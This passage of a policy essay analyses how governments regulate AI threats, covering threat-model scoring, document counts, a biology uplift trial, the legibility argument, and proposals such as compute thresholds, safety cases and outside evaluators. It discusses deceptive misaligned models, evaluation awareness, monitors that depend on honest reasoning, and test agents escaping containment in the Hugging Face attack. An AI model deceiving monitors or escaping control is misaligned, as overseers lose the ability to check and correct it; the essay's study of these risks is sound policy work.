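The table scores five threat models on each criterion, with 2 if the threat meets it, 1 if it partly meets it and 0 if it fails. The scores are rough judgments about how easily a government could act. They don't measure how likely or how bad each threat is.

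| Threat model | Named actor | Bounded task | Experts | Agency | Date | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Deceptive misaligned system | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures among interacting agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In biological misuse, someone uses a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Many countries already treat this as a crime and have agencies that oversee laboratories holding such pathogens. Virologists can mark a model's advice on a laboratory procedure as right or wrong, and an outbreak has a first known case. The task gets only 1 because going from an idea to a weapon takes months and includes buying materials and equipment, so testers can score only parts of the process.

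Testers can score a cyberattack more completely. They copy a company's network, have a model attack the copy and see whether it gets in. Server logs usually show when a real intrusion began, and governments already have cybersecurity offices, one of which receives California's AI incident reports. The actor gets 1 because attackers hide by working through other people's machines. OpenAI's test agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, so there was no criminal to find.

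A regulator with legal powers can give orders to the developer of a deceptive misaligned system, but the developer may know no more about the deception than the regulator does. The danger is a propensity, which testing a limited set of situations can't establish. Experts can recognise a lie in a transcript but disagree about what it proves when they find none. The European AI Office and UK AISI both work on the problem, but both are new, and UK AISI can't give companies orders. Incident reports can record a forged log and its date, but not deception that nobody catches.

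Gradual loss of human influence, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, could happen without deception, criminals or sudden failure, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. The argument is that governments and companies listen to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI systems take over that work, organisations need people less, and people lose their means of pressing for what they want.

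Suppose a city council uses a model to draft its budget, and in the first year officials rewrite a third of the draft. Five years later they approve the draft almost unchanged, the staff who could have written it have retired, and another model answers residents' complaints. The council has lost much of its control over the budget, but nobody could name the day it happened or a person who did wrong. Experts get a score of 1 because they could measure parts of this, such as the share of each draft that officials change, but would not agree on what share is too low, since officials might approve a draft because it is good. Finance ministries, labour departments and election officials each see part of the problem, but none is responsible for checking whether people still make the decisions.

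Interacting agents can cause harm even when each one works as its owner wanted. Suppose ten shops use agents to set prices, and the agents learn that none of them gains from undercutting the others. Customers pay more, although no shop told its agent to fix prices. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, describes such results as "emergent behavior no agent intended" and finds that few existing frameworks cover them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "accountability diffusion" among the consequences, since so many parties share responsibility that nobody is clearly accountable for the harm.

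*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a guide for organisations that use agents, assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in each interaction. It doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. The assumption is sensible for a guide, which needs readers who can act on it, but it leaves out interactions where no organisation governs either agent.

This threat scores 1 on every criterion. The shops are known, but none of them chose the outcome. Researchers can simulate a market, but not every mix of agents that might meet in a real one. Economists can see that prices are high but may struggle to tell collusion from rising costs. Competition authorities pursue price-fixing, though usually by looking for an agreement between people. Gradual price rises also have no specific date, unlike a swarm's attack on a company.

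### What the documents cover

If these criteria matter, official documents should cover weapons and hacking more than the other threats. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 684 federal documents on AI, dated from January 2020 to January 2026, mention each of 24 risks and how many describe detailed measures against it. The documents include bills that never passed.

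In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of the same 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale.

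| Risk | Experts' average chance of catastrophe | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |

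The experts thought weapons and cyberattacks about 1.2 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI pursuing its own goals. Yet nearly three times as many documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, and almost five times as many contain detailed measures on them. Expert concern therefore explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. The gap is widest for concentration of power, which experts rated above misalignment but only one document covers in detail.

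The race between developers is an exception, since 251 documents mention it even though it has no agreed test. Politicians have other reasons to talk about rivalry, especially with China. But only 16 per cent of the documents that mention the race contain detailed measures, compared with 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Measurability may affect whether officials write a procedure for a danger more than whether they mention it.

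The criteria do worse at ranking the remaining threats. Sixty-four documents mention the loss of human agency and only nine mention risks from interacting agents, although the latter score higher in the first table. The loss-of-agency category is broad, since it includes people letting software make important decisions for them. Interacting agents are also a newer concern. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that the MIT risk database, from which Hung and colleagues took their 24 categories, added the category for interacting agents only in April 2025.

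These counts are rough. A language model coded the documents after being compared with human reviewers on only six, and researchers at MIT warn that it tends to record coverage wherever a text uses governance language. An appendix also pairs the definition of weapons with the count for fraud and vice versa, so the figure for weapons and cyberattacks may be 160 documents instead of 112. The study leaves out general laws such as criminal codes, which have long covered hacking and weapons, so the real difference is probably larger.

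Evidence from a wider set of rules points partly the other way. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, company frameworks and international declarations on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable rules. Alignment and control had the highest average of any risk group, at 1.04, ahead of security and conflict at 0.73 and economic risks at 0.30. Voluntary company frameworks raised the alignment average, but the EU's AI Act also scored higher on alignment (1.3) than on security (0.5).

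One person did this scoring, so the exact scores mean little, but the result is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers simply ignore misalignment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also lists evading control separately from weapons. But within Franklin's alignment group, monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide its aims, scored close to zero. Prandi and colleagues found a similar gap in public benchmarks. Franklin's explanation is that rules follow what institutions can already do. Developers already run safety evaluations, whereas a response to job losses would need labour ministries and schools to act together.

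### What a trial did to the favoured threat

Measuring a threat may show that it is smaller than people feared. Leading models had outscored experts on written tests of laboratory biology, which suggested that the models could help an amateur make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helped novices in the laboratory.

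Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

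The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

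Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without. These findings suggest a modest benefit, but they deserve more caution than the main measure, because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished.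 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simplified. But it may also understate the danger, because its models date from mid-2025 and its participants had four hours of training in using them. More skilled users might get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

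Even with these limits, the trial gave officials an estimate of how much a model helps real people, with an upper bound on the average effect, which written tests could not provide. Anyone who treated the written scores as a measure of danger in mid-2025 would have overestimated the danger. The account of gradual loss of influence cannot be tested this way, because nobody can randomly assign 76 countries to do without AI, so it is hard to confirm or refute.

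### Does fixing visible problems speed up release?

Measurable threats may attract most of the research as well as most of the rules. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that this could make a catastrophe more likely. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Scott's legibility concerned what a state can record, whereas Dai's concerns what decision-makers can grasp. The argument has four steps:

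1. Leaders are unlikely to release an advanced system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand is still open.
2. They may well release it while illegible problems are open, because they don't see them.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative value for preventing a catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

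Suppose the legible problems take four years to solve and the illegible ones seven, and leaders release the system as soon as they see no open problem. They release it in year four, three years before the illegible problems are solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in two years, that gap grows to five years. But if a researcher convinces leaders that the illegible problems are real, they wait until year seven to release the system.

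Several readers rejected step 1 of Dai's argument. They expected pressure from competitors to make companies release a system even if someone showed them a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If they are right, solving legible problems doesn't hasten release, and Dai's objection to such work mostly disappears. His own remedy would also be less effective, because leaders who ignore problems they already understand won't delay release for ones a researcher has just explained.

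Another reader thought work on legible problems does harm in a different way, because the fixes can make illegible problems worse. The example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can favour flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. This version of the argument doesn't depend on when leaders release anything, so it can hold even if step 1 is false.

Dai also considers an objection he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving legible problems may be a necessary step towards solving illegible ones. Researchers who learn to align today's models may gain skills they need for much more capable ones. Illegible problems can also become legible. Evaluation awareness was once a suspicion about how models might behave, and evaluators made it legible by counting how often models mention being tested. A sceptical reader added that if people try for years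 to explain how a problem would lead to catastrophe and fail, it probably wouldn't. That argument is fair for problems many people have studied, but weak for those few have looked at.

Developers paused or shelved some models after incidents in 2026, which partly supports step 1. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model until it had dealt with the observed failures. It later released GPT-6 Astra, which had done well on the test built after the Hugging Face attack, although Apollo Research thought its own tests provided little evidence about the model's alignment. This fits Dai's pattern well, since OpenAI fixed the failure everyone had seen but left a less visible problem unresolved when it released the model.

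Other decisions fit it badly. Biological misuse is among the most legible dangers, yet several developers that can no longer rule out a high risk of it from their models have added safeguards and kept selling the models. A legible problem seems to hold up a release mainly when it has just caused an incident. If such delays last weeks, solving the problem sooner would bring a release forward by only weeks, which matters little for a problem that takes years to solve. This evidence is a few decisions, most of them by one company that also supplied the account of its reasons.

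### How much evidence should a rule need?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that when governments demand strong evidence before they regulate, they also systematically neglect dangers that are difficult to study. For example, developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people and easily check that they succeeded, but the model may still show subtler bias in the words and ideas it associates with that group. A government that checked only for hostile statements would conclude that the developer had solved the problem.

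Casper and colleagues make a similar point about dangers without precedent, arguing that engineers neglected safety warnings about the space shuttle Challenger partly because it had completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Companies also control much of the evidence. Lawyers commonly advise staff not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. If regulators wait for evidence before acting, some of it may never be written down.

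Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They defend compute thresholds on this ground.

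On the other side, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. They don't want policymakers to act on speculative figures. The investor Martin Casado wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before governments write new rules. In 2024, a year before the California report, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

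Casper and colleagues point out that five of those seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose, and they compare calls for more research with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Their criticism of the missing disclosure is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the article's argument.

The case for demanding evidence is strongest where no test result could clear a company. If a law let officials block any model that might be hiding its aims, even a model that behaved perfectly in tests could be blocked. Officials could then block any company they chose, including for political reasons, and a court would have no facts to check the decision against. When the threat is biological, a company can defend itself with evidence, such as a trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

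Casper and colleagues reply to a milder form of this worry, that process rules will lead to heavier ones. They say this would happen only if the resulting information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy should work. That is a good defence of a duty to disclose, but it wouldn't justify a power to block models on suspicion. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though they left open how much of this governments should require.

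Process rules would still help with some threats more than others. A developer ordered to look for deception can search its own logs for evidence, but no single party holds all the evidence of the gradual loss of influence. In the city budget example, the council knows how often officials change the draft, the supplier knows how the model works, and the residents know whether anyone still answers them. A reporting duty on AI developers would collect only what the supplier knows.

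## Which changes to the proxies are being tried or proposed?

Current rules require developers to report much less than they know about their models. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed several fixes. Some change only which companies or models a law covers. Others would let officials or outside experts see more of how a model behaves, usually by giving someone more discretion.

| Repair | Adoption in late 2026 | Does it show what a model tends to do? | Discretion it adds | Can a developer predict the result? |
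|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | EU law uses 10^25; proposal in the US | No | None | Yes |
| Trigger based on the company | Revenue tiers in state laws; broader proposals | No | Very little | Yes |
| Designation by an official | Voluntary US scheme; reserve power in the EU | Only if the official looks at it | A great deal | No |
| Agreed compute accounting | Proposal | Slightly | Some, over exemptions | Better than now |
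| Scheduled updates | Yearly advice to California's legislature | No | Some, if an agency sets the figure | Until the next update |
| Coverage of internal use | Partial in state laws; wider in federal bills | Partly | Some | Partly |
| Counting compute when models run | Proposal | No | Some | Hardly, since customers' use varies |
| Safety case | Proposal | Only if the argument relies on it | A great deal | No |
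| Outside evaluators | Voluntary at Anthropic; Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes with deep access, rarely in a compliance audit | Some, for private experts | Partly |

### A lower threshold for large developers

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, it proposed a threshold of 10^25 in a framework for federal law (Anthropic, 2026). The duties would apply to a developer that trains a model above that threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only AI revenue counts, so a large retailer with a small AI team would be exempt.

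In October, Anthropic staff showed members of Congress a draft bill that put the framework into legal language. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story relaying Politico's reporting, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

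David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected the next day. Under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Whether Sacks is right depends mainly on whether the bill keeps the financial test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes that test to the June framework. Renting enough computing power for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and will cost about $2.6 million in 2027 if prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite. A compute threshold alone would therefore cover many start-ups, but adding the financial test would exclude nearly every company that most people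 would call a start-up.

Anthropic's December disclosure partly answers his question about the frontier. If some models that advanced the field in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^26 is too high to catch the most advanced models. A lower threshold would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its framework and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities.

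### Regulating the company

Dean Ball criticised compute thresholds in 2024. In 2025, he and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. They pointed out that a system's abilities and risks increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Rules that describe models can also go out of date quickly. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change so fast.

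The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, still uses a compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would therefore not cover any of three hypothetical companies that each train their largest model with 5 × 10^25 operations: one that sells $20 billion of AI products a year, one that has no product but spends $2 billion a year on research, and a start-up with $50 million in sales and a research budget of $300 million.

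| Rule | Large seller | Laboratory with no product | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, as in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 operations alone | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10^25 operations with Anthropic's financial test | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The research-spending test matters because other company-based triggers would miss a laboratory that kept its best model for internal use and earned nothing from it. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuseonx, the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million American users a month, which an internal model would never reach.

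Regulating companies can also fix a problem exposed by Anthropic's disclosure: a developer may be covered while most of its released models are not. Under the June framework, a covered developer's risk reports would have to include every model it offers to customers, however much compute each one took. But a small company could build an equally dangerous model outside the rules. A company's revenue or research budget also doesn't show what its models tend to do, so a company-based trigger helps with misalignment only through the duties it imposes.

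### Leaving the decision to an official

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary. Mondaq reports that the order set no compute threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

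An official with this power could add a small model as soon as a tester found it dangerous, without waiting for a legislature to change a threshold. The official could also consider whether a model had a record of deceiving its developer, which compute and revenue triggers can't take into account.

But a developer can't predict what the official will decide. The framework that followed the order covers models "with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", neither of which is clearly defined, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. The vagueness matters less while participation is voluntary, but the same words in a binding law could leave a company unsure whether it was complying. The European Commission's decisions to designate models are easier to predict because the AI Act lists the factors it should consider.

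Officials could also abuse the power to suspend models. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's October draft would allow only the Commerce Department to seek a suspension, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

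Critics thought the draft limited discretion too much. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI found the emergency power weaker than in the FRONTIER Act, but acknowledged that narrowing it might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

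The standard of proof is especially important for misalignment. Under the draft, an agency with evidence that a model deceives its monitors would still have to wait for evidence that a catastrophe is imminent before acting.

### Agreeing on how to count

Compute thresholds would work better if everyone counted compute in the same way. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for costing less than $6 million to develop. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that this figure left out the stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. They propose counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, discarded training runs and data generation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended excluding discarded runs, but Casper, Bailey and Schreier regard that exclusion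 as a loophole.

This would resolve the earlier distillation example. Adding the operations used to train the teacher model raises the small model's total from 6 × 10^24 to about 2.06 × 10^26, above both the European and American thresholds. But every small model trained on that teacher's outputs would also exceed them, including any too weak to do harm.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt free, openly available models and data from the compute count, because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. To stop a developer from exploiting this by publishing a half-finished model and then improving it, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger duties. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by choosing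 between data written by people, which is expensive but uses no compute, and data generated by models, which is cheap but uses a lot.

They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a developer wouldn't avoid safety training to stay under a threshold. But such work is hard to separate from work that improves a model. Training an agent to follow instructions, for example, might make it both safer and more useful. Developers would therefore have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. These reports would give officials a little information about propensity, because they could show how much reinforcement learning a model had received and for what purpose, though not what the model had learned from it.

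#### Updates and purposes

Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend updating thresholds as often as every three or six months. California's yearly review only produces advice for the legislature. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and possibly issue rules, with safeguards against excessive discretion. Bullock found almost no rulemaking power in the October draft and much more in the FRONTIER Act. An agency that can change the threshold can keep up with the technology, but companies then have to plan for a threshold that may change, and they will lobby the agency over it.

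A purpose clause in the statute could guide those changes. If the threshold's stated purpose were to find models that might evade control, an agency would have grounds to change the threshold once capable models fell below it. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, made a related point in its comments on the draft California report, praising the idea that policies with different aims need different criteria for whom they cover. A court could create uncertainty by using a purpose clause to extend the law to a company below the threshold, so it would be safer to limit the clause to guiding the agency.

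### Use inside the company and compute after training

State laws already require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use. Anthropic's October draft bill would also let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model and require developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. His reply to critics appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

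The reporting duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to show injury, so it would give officials some evidence of propensity. It would still not cover an agent that escaped its test environment but stayed on its developer's own network.

Which internal models are covered also depends on who decides. Under Anthropic's June framework, risk reports must include internal models that are "substantially riskier" than those on sale. A developer would probably judge this by capability, so it might leave out a model that had ordinary capability scores but was unusually prone to deceive.

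Sacks argued in September that companies already have good reasons to fix misbehaving models, since customers avoid such models and courts can hold the companies liable for damage, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). This argument is reasonable for products but weaker for a model used only inside its developer's laboratory, because no customer sees how it behaves.

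Inference compute is harder to cover than training compute because it is spread over millions of small requests, often sent by software, while training customers are few and easy to identify. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit how people run models, and found that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial use. A cloud firm could, for example, check the identity of large customers and keep records of their use.

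If a provider reviews any account that uses more than 10^21 operations in a day, someone could avoid review by spreading 2 × 10^21 operations evenly over ten accounts, using 2 × 10^20 on each. The provider could look for links between accounts, but this would intrude further on customers' privacy. Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. People can also run small models on their own computers, where no provider keeps records. Even perfect records of inference compute would not show whether a model had pursued its own aims.

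### Requiring an argument instead of a score

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large AI training runs could continue. Britain has required safety cases, with evidence for each claim, from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s. The requirement followed a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

In a safety case, a developer might claim that a model can't escape during training and support this by showing that it fails replication tests, that monitors would catch an attempt, or that it has no tendency to try. If the model clearly lacks the ability to escape, the developer can leave its aims out of the argument. Once the model has the ability, the developer must explain in writing why the monitors or the model's tendencies would prevent an escape. A safety case could therefore reveal an assumption that a test score doesn't show, such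 as that the monitors work only while the model reasons honestly in text.

A safety case can fail if any necessary claim in it is false. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 60 per cent. Reviewers may overlook this because the argument looks thorough.

A safety case for a training run also needs regular updates because the model changes during the run. For example, OpenAI's o3's mentions of being tested became much more frequent partway through its training, so a safety case written earlier would have relied on outdated tests. Requiring a new case before a run continues deals with this better than a single approval at the start.

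Someone then has to decide whether the argument is good enough. If the company decides, the requirement produces useful documents but may not stop any project. If an official decides, they can halt an expensive project over a disputed argument, and a court would have no number to check. Anthropic's framework has a milder version, in which developers would have to publish risk reports at least every six months. Each report would match the model's abilities to ways it could cause harm, list the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. An outside evaluator would then publish a review of the reasoning.

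### Putting outsiders inside

Anthropic has given a team from METR "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. This could provide much better evidence about propensity than any test before release. An evaluator inside the company could read logs of ordinary work, ask engineers how they designed a training reward, and learn about misbehaviour the company would not otherwise disclose. METR had no such access at OpenAI when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face attack, and depended on what the company would share.

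The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a weaker measure, because they mostly check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* interprets OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsement of the bill as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be burdensome.

The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies. Licensed private organisations would judge whether a company's framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it, including for models it uses internally. A verifier could therefore reject a limit as loose as the 60 per cent of simulated escapes in the earlier audit example. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this kind of verification, welcomed the fact that the bill does not write a testing method into law. Verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke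 the licences of those that did poor work.

This would shift much discretion to private experts. Amuseonx warns that a shortage of qualified verifiers could keep new competitors out even if the safety standard were fair. The bill would have Congress's auditors examine the market for verifiers every year, which would reveal a shortage but not end it.

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and assigning highly rated ones to companies at random. The October draft only requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and lets companies pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Bullock argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He credited the draft with keeping auditors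 on continuously and giving them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent companies from shopping for evaluators.

Sacks doubts that existing evaluators are independent. He claimed in September that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and accused leading companies of wanting the same evaluators to police less advanced competitors. His post didn't show that these ties had affected any of METR's findings. But his objection shows why the rules on funding and conflicts of interest matter, because an evaluator's judgment of a model's tendencies is harder for outsiders to reproduce than a test score.

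Evaluators' reporting duties matter as much as their access. Under the October draft, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an "imminent enumerated risk". An evaluator might watch a model hide things from its monitors for months without judging a catastrophe imminent. Requiring evaluators to report attempts to defeat safeguards would make better use of their access, though somebody would have to separate the serious attempts from the trivial ones.

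### How much should officials check?

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends the transparency required by the three state laws as "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, published safety frameworks hold companies to their commitments without writing a specific test into law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, interprets SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and government checks their claims. It says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. It also treats the law as a first step, so the two studies disagree less about what the states have done than about how much checking the states' measures need. Carnegie's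 emphasis on checking seems better founded for misalignment, because a company can follow its published framework exactly and still not know what its model would do outside a test.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, but the form of any federal AI law remains unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reports. If that version passes, California could require reports of every loss of control, and Illinois could let its auditors judge whether a company's safety limits are adequate.
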